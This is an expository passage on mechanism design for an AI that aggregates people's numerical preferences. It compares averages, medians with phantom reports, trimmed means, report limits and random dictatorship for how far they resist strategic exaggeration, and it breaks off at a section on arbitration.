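The theorem shows that profitable lies exist, but not how common they are or how easy they are to find, as Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) point out in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons people might not tell such lies. Resistance to lying is also only one desirable property of a rule. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) weigh it alongside accuracy and consistency across linked questions, and find the median imperfect but better overall than the average.

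Critics of the theorem's practical importance mainly argue that parties know too little about each other, that a profitable lie is too hard to compute, and that one voter among many has too little influence. All three arguments are stronger for elections than for averaging positions.

**Limited information.** Ana could lie safely because she knew how Ben and Carla would rank the cities. Aziz and Lam (2021), in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, consider a voter who knows only which outcomes are possible after each report. They call a rule obviously manipulable if some profitable lie improves either the best or the worst outcome the voter could face. Many rules are not obviously manipulable, including every rule under which an option wins whenever all voters but one rank it first. This is not much reassurance, because plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places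 wins, also passes the test, and people generally consider it one of the easiest rules to manipulate.

The average rule fails it. Suppose the party at 25 in the running example knows nothing about the other four. If it reports honestly, the outcome could be anywhere from 5 to 85. If it reports 0, the range is 0 to 80. Its best case is 25 either way, but its worst case improves from 85 to 80, assuming outcomes equally far above and below 25 are equally bad for it. Any party can improve its worst case by exaggerating away from the centre of the scale, unless it wants exactly 50 or is already at an end.

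Beyond the worst case, a party only needs to guess whether the others' reports will average more or less than its own ideal point. If they average more, an honest report leaves the outcome too high. If they average less, it leaves the outcome too low. Ana needed to know much more than this. A party that wants 5 out of 100 can conclude with almost no information that the others' reports will probably be higher.

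Parties nearer the centre sometimes guess wrong about which way to exaggerate. Suppose ideal points are independent and equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and the other parties are honest. If a party always exaggerates away from the centre, it chooses the wrong direction 25 percent of the time with two parties, but only about 12 percent with five. Choosing the right direction still doesn't guarantee a gain, because a party can overshoot.

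Learning just one other party's report can remove the risk completely. Suppose the party at 5 learns that one of the others will report 25. If it reports honestly, the outcome will be at least 6. Reporting 0 instead lowers the outcome by 1 point, to no less than 5, so the lie helps no matter what the other three report.

Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, measures how many other voters' reports a voter must know before it can have a lie that might help and can't hurt. With five voters and the median rule, the number is three, even if preferences aren't single-peaked. Under the average rule, one report was enough for the party at 5. Yoshimura proves that three is the highest possible number for any rule that uses only each voter's first choice, treats voters equally, respects unanimity, and keeps the winner in place when another voter switches to it.

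Yoshimura also shows that lying can be safe even under a rule where it is rarely profitable. One such rule keeps the status quo unless every voter names the same alternative. An earlier result shows that when there are more voters than options, no rule in a similar class has fewer situations in which someone can gain by lying. But a voter who sees one person name a different alternative knows that their favourite can't win. If they prefer the other person's alternative to the status quo, they can safely switch to it. An AI that looks for unanimous agreement could create the same incentive.

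For some voting rules, finding a lie that gets the voter a better result is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case as the number of options grows. To test what a manipulator could learn anyway, Holliday and colleagues trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically under eight rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own voter's preferences and one of six kinds of partial information about the other voters.

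With two of the three methods of generating preferences, sufficiently large networks learned to gain by manipulating all eight rules, knowing only which candidate a majority preferred in each pair. One of these was Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores and is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow. The gains varied greatly between rules and were much larger under the Borda count than under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. With the third method, even the best networks couldn't gain under three of the rules, including Nanson's.

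These results partly support the critics, because the choice of rule can make lying much less rewarding. But computation isn't much of an obstacle to lying in a small group. Six options have only 720 possible rankings, and a computer can try them all if the other reports are known. Holliday and colleagues point out that people might use a neural network to help them vote strategically. Under the average rule, a party doesn't need that help, because it can work out its best report with one multiplication and one subtraction.

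Holliday and colleagues note that one person can almost never change the result of an election with thousands of voters. This is a good reason not to worry much about individual lies in large elections, but it is less relevant to an AI that sets the temperature for five people.

It also doesn't carry over directly to large averages, because every report moves an average a little. Among 1,000 parties, one that reports 0 instead of 50 lowers the outcome by 0.05 points. A party may not bother to exaggerate for so small a change, but if 400 parties exaggerate this way, the outcome falls by 20 points. They don't have to coordinate, since each can see that a lower report moves the average in the direction it wants.

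## Using a median instead of an average

Under the median rule, a party with single-peaked preferences can never gain by exaggerating, because any false report that changes the outcome moves it away from what the party wants. Suppose a party's ideal point is below the median when it reports honestly. Reporting a lower number leaves the median unchanged, while reporting a higher one either leaves it unchanged or raises it further from the party's ideal point. The reverse holds for a party above the median, and a party at the median already has its favourite outcome. This is true whatever the other parties report, so a party doesn't have to guess whether they are lying.

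In the running example, the median is 25. If the parties at 5 and 15 report 0 and the parties at 65 and 85 report 100, the median is still 25. If the others report truthfully, the party at 65 could change the outcome by reporting 0, but that would lower it to 15.

With an even number of parties, there are two middle reports, and the rule has to pick one. Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location*, pick the lower. Many spreadsheets and programming libraries instead return the midpoint, which brings back the incentive to exaggerate. If the party at 85 left the group, the midpoint would be 20, halfway between 15 and 25, and the party at 25 could raise the midpoint to 25 by reporting 35. With only two parties, a median calculated this way is the same as the average.

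### Phantoms and Moulin's theorem

A designer who thinks 25 is too low for this group can change the outcome and keep the rule strategyproof by adding *phantoms*, which are fixed extra reports included before taking the median. Phantoms don't depend on what anyone reports, so a party can treat them like other parties' reports, and the proof above still applies.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin proved that no other rules that ask each party for one number and treat all parties alike are strategyproof. As *New characterizations of strategy-proofness under single-peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2023) states the theorem, such a rule is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences if and only if its outcome is the median of the n reports and n + 1 phantoms. If the designer also wants a unanimous group to get what it asks for, one phantom must be at each end of the scale. Those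 two cancel out, which leaves n − 1, or four phantoms for five parties.

The proof depends on how little a strategyproof rule can respond to a report. Suppose a party reports 15 and the outcome is 40. Then any other report from 0 to 40 must also produce 40. If another report produced a lower outcome, some party with an ideal point of 15 would lie to get it. If reporting 30 produced an outcome of 50, a party that wanted 30 would gain by reporting 15.

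An AI using a strategyproof rule could therefore replace every report below the outcome with 0 and every report above it with 100, and the outcome would not change. If the outcome isn't one of the reports, it depends only on how many reports are above it. With five parties that number runs from zero to five, so the rule has six fixed outcomes, which are the phantoms.

Suppose two of the five parties report values above the outcome and three report values below it. The outcome is then the phantom for two parties. The phantoms for zero and one are no higher, and the phantoms for three, four and five are no lower. With two phantoms and three reports on one side and three phantoms and two reports on the other, the outcome is the median of all eleven numbers. A similar count works when the outcome is one of the reports.

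The theorem requires the rule to work for every single-peaked preference, including that of a party that would rather get 30 points too few than 10 too many. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness*, show that if parties care only about distance from their ideal points, some additional rules, whose outcomes can jump, are also strategyproof. But this gives a designer little extra freedom. Aziz and colleagues point out that only phantom rules remain if the rule must also treat parties alike and never choose an outcome when another is better for some party and worse for none.

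### Getting the strategic average from honest reports

Suppose the designer puts phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80 in the running example. The nine numbers, in order, are 5, 15, 20, 25, 40, 60, 65, 80 and 85, and their median is 40. The average rule also gives 40 in equilibrium, but only after three parties report 0 and two report 100.

The two rules agree because they give a group of a given size the same power. Under the average rule, two parties that report 100 while the other three report 0 bring the outcome to 40. With these phantoms, two parties that want more than 40 can also raise the median to 40, but they need a third party to raise it further. Aziz and colleagues prove that for any number of parties n, if the n − 1 phantoms are spaced evenly across the scale, the median when everyone reports honestly matches the outcome of every equilibrium of the average rule.

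The same approach works when parties have unequal weights. Moulin also proved a version of his theorem for rules that treat parties differently, in which the designer fixes a level for every possible group of parties. The outcome is

max over all groups S of min(level of S, lowest report in S)

so a group can raise the outcome to its level if all its members ask for at least that much. To match the equilibrium of a weighted average, the designer sets each group's level to its share of the total weight. Suppose the party at 85 has 40 percent of the weight and the other four have 15 percent each. The parties at 85 and 65 together have 55 percent and both want more than 55, so they can raise the outcome to 55. No other group can raise it further.

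Evenly spaced phantoms also let the AI learn what each party wants, which it can't do when parties report only 0 or 100, and parties no longer have to predict each other's reports. When four parties wanted 40, one wanted 100 and their ideal points were private, the four overshot under the average rule and the outcome was 20. With evenly spaced phantoms, the outcome is 40.

Some people will exaggerate out of habit even when it can't help them. Under any phantom rule, this does no harm unless their report crosses the outcome. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the outcome is still 40 if the party at 25 reports 0. Under the plain median, the same report would lower the outcome from 25 to 15 and leave that party worse off.

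Adding phantom votes (fixed positions counted alongside the parties' reports) to the median can't recover the average of the parties' true preferences, which is 39 in the running example. With evenly spaced phantom votes, the median can be as far from that average as the average rule's result is in equilibrium.

Jennings and colleagues prove that evenly spaced phantoms are still the best strategyproof choice for a designer who wants to minimise squared distances and considers every ideal point equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. To see why, suppose the outcome is a phantom at a, with k of the n parties above it. On average, the parties above want (100 + a)/2 and the parties below want a/2, so the expected mean of all the ideal points is a/2 + 50k/n. The best outcome is that mean, so a should be 100k/n. With two of five parties above, the phantom should be at 40.

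### Where to put the phantoms

The phantoms can also be spaced unevenly. With five parties and four phantoms, the outcome is the median of nine numbers, so it is above a given value when at least five of them are. That takes three parties if two phantoms are above the value, but only one if all four are.

| Phantoms | What the rule does | Outcome in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | Gives the plain median, so any three parties that agree get what they want | 25 |
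| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Chooses the lowest report, so any party can block an increase | 5 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | Stays at 50 unless all five parties want to move in the same direction | 50 |
| 0, 30, 30, 100 | Stays at 30 unless at least four parties want to move in the same direction | 30 |
| 20, 20, 80, 80 | Gives the plain median, but goes below 20 or above 80 only if all five parties want that | 25 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | Lets each further party that wants more raise the outcome by up to another 20 points | 40 |

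A majority has full control when the phantoms are at the ends of the scale, and less when some are inside it. Placing several phantoms at the same value makes that value a default, such as last year's budget, and the more phantoms are there, the more parties it takes to change the outcome. Whoever chooses the default also has power over the result. If the four phantoms at 50 were at 70 instead, the outcome would be 70, even though four of the five parties want less.

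An AI could run any rule in the table as a series of yes-or-no votes on whether to go higher. *Optimal Voting Rules* adapts the successive voting that European legislatures use by letting the required majority differ between alternatives. This version can reproduce any strategyproof rule that treats parties alike and respects unanimity. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, going above 0 requires one yes vote, going above 20 requires two, and so on. People may find this easier to accept than a calculation with invented reports, though the outcome is the same.

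A designer can also use all n + 1 phantoms to keep the outcome within limits. If the lowest phantom for a thermostat is at 18 degrees and the highest at 24, the temperature never leaves that range. However, the AI will then refuse to set 17 degrees even if everyone asks for it.

The positions of evenly spaced phantoms depend on where the scale ends, and so does the equilibrium of the average rule. If the scale in the running example ran to 200, the phantoms would be at 40, 80, 120 and 160, and the outcome would be 65 instead of 40. The plain median would still be 25. A designer who has no good reason for choosing a particular maximum should probably not let it affect the result this much.

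### The case against the median

Critics object that the median ignores how far each party's preference is from the outcome. If the top two parties in the running example wanted 26 and 27 instead of 65 and 85, the outcome would still be 25. This looks like a serious defect to someone who cares how much each party loses.

The median does take the parties' total distance from the outcome into account. Raising the outcome from 25 to 26 would move it a point closer to two parties and a point further from three. *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (2025) describes the median as the only strategyproof rule that minimises the total distance on a line. This won't convince someone who thinks large losses deserve extra weight, but no strategyproof rule can satisfy them completely. If the outcome rose when a party above it reported a higher number, that party would have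 a reason to exaggerate.

The objection about minorities is harder to answer. Under the median rule, a group with 49 percent of the voters can get nothing, as in the example of the Arabic and Hebrew schools. Renault and Trannoy say that a rule protects a minority if it moves the outcome from the median towards the minority, but not past the ideal point of the minority's own median member. They set the limit there because a campaign to secede, for example, would probably need the support of most of the minority.

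Renault and Trannoy prove that the average rule protects a minority if the minority's percentage of the total weight is higher than the median outcome and lower than the ideal point of its median member. In the running example, the parties at 65 and 85 have 40 percent of the weight and the median outcome is 25. The average rule protects them by raising the outcome to 40.

Not every minority gains this way. When parties have equal weights, the average rule moves the outcome from the median towards the centre of the scale, which helps a minority only if its preference lies in that direction. Suppose five parties want 55, 60, 70, 75 and 90. The median is 70, but the average rule gives 60 in equilibrium, which is worse for the party at 90. Renault and Trannoy acknowledge that small or poor minorities often lose, but respond that even a small minority gains if the majority's position is extreme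 enough. If four parties want 10 and one wants 90, the average rule gives 20 instead of 10.

A median with evenly spaced phantoms produces the same outcomes as the average rule does in equilibrium, so it gives minorities the same protection. Renault and Trannoy's argument is therefore a good reason to reject the plain median, but not to keep averaging.

Aziz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a fairness test. On a scale from 0 to 100, if k of n parties share an ideal point, the outcome must be within 100 − 100k/n of it. If three parties want 0 and two want 100, the outcome must be within 60 points of 100, so at least 40. The plain median gives 0, which fails the test. They prove that evenly spaced phantoms are the only strategyproof way to pass. When k parties report 100 and the rest report 0, the outcome is the k-th phantom, so the test requires that phantom to be at 100k/n.

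This protection can increase the total distance between the outcome and the parties' ideal points. If four parties want 0 and one wants 100, evenly spaced phantoms give an outcome of 20 and a total distance of 160, compared with 100 under the plain median. Aziz and colleagues measure each party's welfare as the length of the scale minus its distance from the outcome, which gives totals of 340 and 400 here. In large groups, the best possible total can be about 21 percent higher than the total with evenly spaced phantoms. No rule that passes the test, including rules that parties can manipulate, has a better worst case.

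A compromise with a smaller welfare loss puts half of the phantoms at 100/n and half at 100 − 100/n, as in the row with 20, 20, 80 and 80. It guarantees only that no party is more than 100 − 100/n points from the outcome. In large groups the loss almost disappears, but so does the guarantee, since with a hundred parties one could still be 99 points away.

Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, makes a different case for averaging. In his model, each member has private information that affects what the others should want, as when each member has studied a different part of a proposal. The designer chooses which reports to allow so as to maximise total welfare. If the members' information is uniformly distributed, the average then does better than the median for any number of members. With many members, this also holds for a broad class of other distributions.

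Averaging with limits on reports can do much better than taking a median, even when parties care only about their own ideal points. Suppose two parties' ideal points are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Under the median rule with a phantom at 50, the expected squared gap between the outcome and the honest average is 104. The average rule also gives 104 if parties can report anything from 0 to 100. But if they can report only numbers between about 17 and 83, the figure falls to 46, which is better than any strategyproof rule can achieve here. The limits prevent the worst exaggeration, and the average still responds to both reports.

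This result depends on the parties knowing how ideal points are distributed and working out their best reports from that. The designer also has to know the distribution to choose the limits. A median needs none of this, so it is safer for an AI that meets a new group each time. Rosar's argument is a reason to consider a limited average for an AI that handles thousands of similar cases and has good data on what people want.

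### When preferences are not single-peaked

The proof that the median is strategyproof fails if a party prefers both ends of the scale to the middle, like the party that would rather have no road than half a road. A designer therefore needs to know how easily such a party could find a lie that benefits it.

For phantom rules, Yoshimura gives a simple formula for how many other reports a party must know before it can lie safely. With n − 1 phantoms and a finite list of options, the number is

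1 + min(phantoms at the lowest option, phantoms at the highest option)

Phantoms are fixed values counted alongside the parties' reports when taking the median. On a scale from 0 to 100, the plain median of five reports is the same as a median with two phantoms at each end, so it takes at least three parties to pull the result outside the range of the others' reports. With phantoms at 0, 30, 30 and 100, two parties can be enough. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, one can be enough.

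Suppose the options are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and a party wants no road but thinks that any road should be as complete as possible. It therefore likes 0 best, then 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. The phantoms are at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the party learns that one other party will report 20. The outcome can't be 0 now, because at most four of the nine numbers can be 0. Among the remaining options, the party prefers higher outcomes to lower ones, so it can safely report 100. If the other three parties also report 100, the lie raises the outcome from 60 to 80.

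Under the plain median, the party would need to know that three others will report more than 0 before it could be sure that the outcome couldn't be 0. Yoshimura proves that when the number of parties is odd, no other phantom rule of this kind requires as much information as the plain median. The phantoms that protect minorities therefore make the rule easier to manipulate safely if some preferences aren't single-peaked.

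An older measure ranks the rules differently. It compares them by which preferences could ever give a party a reason to lie, however much the party would need to know. Yoshimura notes that on this measure the plain median is among the most manipulable phantom rules when the number of parties is odd. Whatever one party reports, the others can still bring about any outcome, so a lie could benefit that party in many situations. Phantoms inside the scale can rule out some of those situations.

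Which measure matters more depends on what the parties can find out. If colleagues discuss their positions before they report, a party may easily learn one or two of the others' reports, and the plain median's higher threshold is useful. If the AI collects reports privately from strangers, a party is unlikely to know any of the others' reports. Yoshimura's measure counts only lies that carry no risk, so a party willing to gamble may lie with less information than the formula implies.

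## Keeping an average while limiting extreme reports

The median removes the reward for exaggerating by ignoring how far each report is from the outcome. A designer who wants distance to count can keep the average and drop the most extreme reports, or narrow the range of reports the AI accepts. The designer can also have the AI pick one party's report at random, which gives the average of the parties' honest reports over many picks but not in any single one.

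### Dropping the highest and lowest reports

A *trimmed mean* leaves out a fixed number of the highest reports and the same number of the lowest, then averages the rest. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, give the example of figure skating, where the highest and lowest scores don't count. Another example is LIBOR, formerly the main benchmark for lending rates between banks, which left out the top and bottom quarter of the banks' figures. Trimming as many reports as possible gives the median. With five reports, for example, dropping two from each end leaves only the middle one.

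Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, quote a 2013 recommendation by an international body of securities regulators, which favoured trimmed means because they reduce the individual incentive to manipulate. LIBOR used trimming, but members of its panel still faced criminal and civil manipulation charges, which ended in huge settlements, according to Rausser and colleagues.

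In the running example, the parties want 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85. If they report honestly and the AI drops one report from each end, it averages 15, 25 and 65 and gets 35. The party at 85 can't gain by reporting 100, because the AI drops its report either way. But a dropped report can still affect the outcome by changing which other reports count. If the party at 25 reports 0, the AI drops the 0, averages 5, 15 and 65, and gets 28.3.

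The party at 25 actually has more power than it had under the plain average. If the others are honest, it can move the trimmed mean anywhere from 28.3 to 55, compared with 34 to 54 before, because each report that counts now has a weight of a third instead of a fifth. When the AI drops one report from each end, the most that one of n parties can move the outcome is

(highest other report − lowest other report) / (n − 2)

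Trimming therefore protects best against a single exaggerator in a group that otherwise agrees. If four judges' scores lie within 3 points of each other, a fifth judge can move the result by at most 1 point. In a real dispute, the other reports are far apart, so the protection is weak.

### What trimming does when everyone exaggerates

Nash equilibrium can't predict the result here. Suppose all five parties want less than 90 but report 90. This is an equilibrium because the AI would drop any single report that differed, so no party can change the outcome alone. Louis and colleagues show that any outcome can arise this way.

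They therefore use a stricter concept, the *strong equilibrium*, which is a set of reports where no group of parties can all gain by changing their reports together. Five reports of 90 are not a strong equilibrium. If the parties at 5 and 15 both switch to 0, the outcome drops to 60, which both prefer.

Louis and colleagues prove that, for an odd number of parties with single-peaked preferences, every trimmed mean has a strong equilibrium and all its strong equilibria give the same outcome. Unless the AI trims all the way to the median, every party that wants less than this outcome reports 0 in these equilibria, and every party that wants more reports 100. If no two parties have the same ideal point, at most one party reports anything other than 0 or 100.

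In the running example, three parties report 0 and two report 100. The AI drops one 0 and one 100, then averages the remaining 0, 0 and 100 to get 33.3. Neither side can move the result further in its favor, even by acting together. A group with members from both sides can't agree on a change, because any change in the result helps one side and hurts the other. But if the low parties had reported more than 0, they could have gained by moving to 0 together.

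More generally, if j of n parties report 100, the others report 0 and the AI drops t reports from each end, the outcome is

100 × (j − t) / (n − 2t)

or the nearer end of the scale if the formula gives a number outside it. With five parties and one report dropped from each end, the possible values for one to four high parties are 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100. The equilibrium outcome is the median of the ideal points and these four values. A designer can therefore get the same result from honest reports by using the four values as phantoms.

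As trimming increases, the values below 50 move down and those above 50 move up. Louis and colleagues prove that the equilibrium outcome then moves closer to the median party's ideal point and further from the centre of the scale, or stays where it is. In the running example, it goes from 40 with no trimming to 33.3 and then to 25. This is the opposite of the moderating effect many people expect from trimming.

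Trimming honest reports doesn't always move the result in the same direction. Louis and colleagues give a second example, with ideal points of 0, 0, 30, 36 and 100. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 33.2, the average after dropping one report from each end is 22, and the median is 30. In equilibrium, the same three rules give 36, 33.3 and 30. A designer who tested trimming on honest reports would therefore expect 22, but strategic reports would produce 33.3.

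Trimming also takes influence away from small minorities. If four parties want 10 and one wants 90, the equilibrium outcome is 20 under the plain average but 10 with one report dropped from each end. In the published version of *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), Louis and colleagues find that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of the worst-off party. Both effects appear in the running example, where the total distance between the outcome and the ideal points falls from 145 to about 138, but the party at 85 ends up 52 points away instead of 45.

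The theory assumes that parties know each other's ideal points and that a group will find any joint change that benefits all its members. Strangers who report once and in private may not behave this way. In Louis and colleagues' laboratory test, however, outcomes were closer to the equilibrium than to what honest reports would have produced.

### Judges whose scores are public

Krumer and colleagues found a real setting where trimming seems to have made people more honest. In freeski halfpipe, judges score each run from 0 to 100, and some of them score athletes from their own country. Until a rule change in the 2018/19 season, the result was the average of five judges' scores. Since then, panels have had six or occasionally seven judges, and the highest and lowest scores don't count.

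The data cover 29,383 scores from World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games. Before the change, judges gave compatriots an average of 0.43 points more than the rest of the panel did in men's competitions, and 0.58 points more in women's. Afterwards, the difference was −0.10 points in men's competitions and 0.21 in women's. Krumer and colleagues also compared scores for the same run and scores by the same judge. They found significant favouritism before the change and mostly insignificant favouritism after it.

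A judge could still help a compatriot under the new rule by giving the highest score. That score is deleted, but the second-highest one then stays in the average. Krumer and colleagues suggest that judges hold back to protect their reputations. The official results show each judge's scores with the deleted ones struck out, so a judge who inflates a score risks a visible correction. An automatic alert for large gaps between judges came into use around a season later and may explain some of the improvement, but the spread of scores for the same run did not shrink after that.

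This evidence probably applies best to an AI that pools expert ratings. The judges are supposed to apply a common standard, so a score far from the others looks like a mistake or a favour. People who want different temperatures have no common standard. If an AI publicly named the people whose reports it dropped, it would embarrass the parties at 5 and 85 even though they had reported truthfully.

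Franaszek and Lewandowski's *Consensus Seeking* studies a variant for the Borda count that has the same problem. The juror furthest from the average loses their vote, so jurors have a reason to move towards the average. The rule is likely to reduce manipulation if their preferences are already similar. If an AI applied it to the five honest reports in the running example, it would exclude the party at 85, and the outcome would fall from 39 to 27.5. That party would then have a reason to misreport by understating what it wants.

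### Narrowing the range of reports

If the AI accepts only reports between L and H, one of n parties can move the average by at most (H − L)/n. With five parties on a 100-point scale, limiting reports to between 20 and 80 reduces this maximum from 20 points to 12.

Limiting reports also reduces what each party gains by lying. In the running example, if everyone reports as honestly as the limits allow, the reports are 20, 20, 25, 65 and 80, and the average is 42. The party at 25 can lower this average by only 1 point, by reporting 20, compared with 5 points without limits. The party at 65 can raise it by 3 points instead of 7.

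In equilibrium, the reports are 20, 20, 20, 80 and 80, and the outcome is 44. That is further from the honest average of 39 than the 40 the parties reach when they can use the whole scale. Most of the gap from 39 comes from the limits, which raise the average to 42 even if nobody exaggerates. The parties at 5 and 15 have to report 20 even if they are honest, and if all five parties wanted 5, they would still get 20.

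The position of the range can matter more than its width. Ranges of 0 to 60 and 40 to 100 are both as wide as 20 to 80, but the first gives an outcome of 25 and the second gives 64. Anyone who can choose the limits has more influence over this group's outcome than any of its members.

Economists disagree about whether narrowing the range makes people better off. Rausser and colleagues prove two results about a symmetric version of their committee model, in which each biased member has a counterpart with the opposite bias:

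- If the range is too narrow to include every rating that an honest member might give, widening it makes all members better off.
- Once the range includes all those ratings, widening it further makes no difference to anyone's expected payoff, although biased members exaggerate more.

The second result holds because exaggeration that others can predict does no harm in this model. When the AI extends the scale by a point at each end, a biased member exaggerates by one more point, the others allow for it, and the limits cut off the member's reports exactly as often as before. Rausser and colleagues conclude that the range should include every possible honest rating, and describe this as an argument for free speech.

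They acknowledge that earlier work, including an early version of Rosar's paper, reached the opposite conclusion. In the two-party example based on Rosar's approach, limits near 17 and 83 more than halved the expected squared error. The conclusions differ because reports respond differently to what people know or want. A committee member adds a fixed amount to an honest rating, so the report rises by 1 point when the honest rating does. In the two-party example, a party that wants p reports 2 × p − 50, so the report rises twice as fast as the preference. If the parties want 60 and 70, they report 70 and 90, and the outcome is 80, more than either wants. An upper limit of 83 reduces the outcome to about 77.

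An AI that pools people's findings should therefore set limits wide enough to include every honest answer. Narrower limits can help when people report their own preferences, but only if the designer knows how those preferences are distributed and sets the limits to match.

### Drawing one party by lot

Under *random dictatorship*, the AI picks one party at random, with equal probability, and carries out that party's report. The rule is strategyproof because a party's report matters only if the AI picks that party, which then gets exactly what it asked for. This holds even if preferences aren't single-peaked, so a party that would rather have no road than half a road can safely say so.

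In the running example, the outcomes 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 each have a 20 percent chance. Their expected value is 39, the average of the true ideal points. Neither the plain average nor a median with phantoms could produce this value once parties were free to exaggerate. The ends of the scale do not affect the result.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, consider a proposal to decide how self-driving cars should act in unavoidable accidents by averaging people's moral priorities. In their model of a majority and a minority, averaging gives the minority less than its share of the disputed cases, even if everyone is honest. Under random dictatorship, where one randomly chosen person decides, the minority's chance of deciding equals its share of the population.

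Gibbard's 1977 theorem explains why a designer can't easily find a more attractive lottery. Every strategyproof scheme for turning rankings into probabilities is a lottery over *unilateral* schemes, where only one party can affect the result, and *duple* schemes, where only two fixed options can win.

A strategyproof scheme can respond to a change in a ranking only in a limited way. Suppose a party ranks a first, b second and c third, and then swaps b and c. If the swap raised the probability of a, a party that cared almost entirely about getting a would make the swap even if it preferred b to c. If the swap lowered the probability of a, such a party would rank b above c even if it preferred c. So the probability of a must stay the same, and the swap can only shift probability between b and c.

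Two further results narrow the choice when there are at least three options. The first, which Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, adds the condition that the scheme never chooses an option if everyone prefers another. Duple schemes fail this condition, because everyone may prefer a third option to the two that can win. Only lotteries over dictatorships remain, so the designer can decide only each party's chance of being the dictator.

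The second result requires that no other lottery would be better for everyone. Only an ordinary dictatorship, with the same dictator every time, is both strategyproof and able to meet this condition. Random dictatorship must therefore sometimes give the parties a lottery when all of them would prefer a different one.

This happens in the running example if parties care about squared distance. Compared with a certain outcome of 39, the lottery adds 944, the variance of the five ideal points, to each party's expected squared distance. All five would prefer 39 to the lottery, and would even prefer the 40 that the average rule gives after everyone has exaggerated. For any group, the expected total squared distance under random dictatorship is exactly twice the total at the honest average.

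Parties that care about plain distance have less reason to object to the lottery. Those at 5 and 85 are indifferent between it and a certain 39, but the party at 25 expects to be 26 points from the outcome instead of 14. The AI can't fix this by skipping the draw and choosing the expected value of 39, because that would restore the average rule, and the parties would exaggerate again.

Repeating the draw makes a lottery fairer but does little to reduce its risk. If the AI draws a new party every morning to set the office temperature, each gets its way about one day in five, but the office is still too hot or too cold for most people on most days. Feffer and colleagues also report the objection that a lottery is unsuitable for momentous decisions, and suggest that decisions about the ethics of self-driving cars may be among them.

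A scheme that uses only a little chance doesn't help when parties may hold any ranking. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proves that such a scheme is either manipulable or dictatorial if it respects unanimity.

A designer who knows that preferences are single-peaked has more freedom, because Gibbard's theorem assumes that any ranking is possible. The AI could draw three of the five parties at random and take the median of their reports. No party could gain by lying, whichever three the AI drew. In the running example, 15 and 65 would each have a 30 percent chance of being the outcome, and 25 would have a 40 percent chance. The expected value would be 34 instead of 39, but the variance would fall from 944 to 429, and 5 and 85 could not occur.

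### Honesty, moderation and minority influence

The table compares the three designs with the plain average. The first three rows show equilibrium outcomes, and the row for random dictatorship shows outcomes assuming honest reports.

| Design | Can exaggerating pay? | Parties at 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 | Distance of the party at 85 | Four parties at 10 and one at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Yes | 40 | 45 | 20 |
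| One report dropped from each end | Yes, but little if the others nearly agree | 33.3 | 52 | 10 |
| Reports limited to 20–80 | Yes, but the limits cap the gain | 44 | 41 | 32 |
| Random dictatorship | No | Any of the five ideal points, 39 on average | 46 on average, 80 at worst | 10 or 90, 26 on average |

Of the three methods, only random dictatorship gives parties no reason to exaggerate, but it is also the only one that can carry out the most extreme request. Limiting the range of reports gives the most moderate outcomes, in the sense that they stay near the centre of the scale, even if no party wants an outcome there.

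The limits also seem to help the lone party at 90 more than the other methods do, but much of that help comes from forcing the other four to ask for at least 20. A lone party at 50 would get the same outcome of 32. Under random dictatorship, the expected outcome does depend on what the lone party wants, and would fall from 26 to 18 if it wanted 50 instead of 90. With trimming, the outcome would be 10 in both cases.

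## Two parties in dispute: splitting the difference or choosing one offer

With only two parties, a median that takes the lower report always gives the party that wants less the outcome it asked for. Adding a phantom report helps, but when the parties want outcomes on opposite sides of it, the outcome is the phantom's value. With a phantom at 50, parties that want 40 and 60 get 50, and so do parties that want 10 and 51.

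Labour arbitration suggests a way to choose the phantom's value case by case. In *conventional arbitration*, a third party with the authority to impose a settlement when negotiations fail hears the facts, forms a view of what would be fair and may award anything. An AI could form such a view without regard to the offers, use it as the phantom and award the median of the three values. Neither party could then gain by exaggerating, for the same reason as under any other phantom rule. But an arbitrator who knows the offers may let them influence the award.

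### What happens when the midpoint counts

Suppose the low party offers a, the high party offers b, and the arbitrator thinks z would be fair. If the arbitrator gives the midpoint of the offers a weight w between 0 and 1, then

award = w × (a + b)/2 + (1 − w) × z

Each point the high party adds to its offer raises the award by w/2. If w is 0.2, z is 50 and the offers are 40 and 60, the award is 50. If the high party asks for 100 instead, the award rises to 54.

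A small weight reduces the gain from exaggerating, but it doesn't make the exaggeration smaller. A party that really wants 60 can't get the award above 54 here, so it does best by asking for the maximum. At any weight above zero, a union that wants as much as possible, or an employer that wants to pay as little as possible, has a reason to name the most extreme figure on the scale.

Arbitrators might discount offers that are far apart. Farber and Bazerman (1986), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, let the weight on the offers depend on the gap between them. To see how this affects the incentive to exaggerate, suppose the weight on the offers' midpoint is 1 minus the gap divided by 100, and z is again 50. With offers of 40 and 60, the award is 50. The high party's best reply to 40 is still 100, which raises the award to 58 even though the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The low party's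 best reply to 100 is 0, which reduces the weight to 0, so the arbitrator ignores both offers and awards 50.

### Whether arbitrators split the difference

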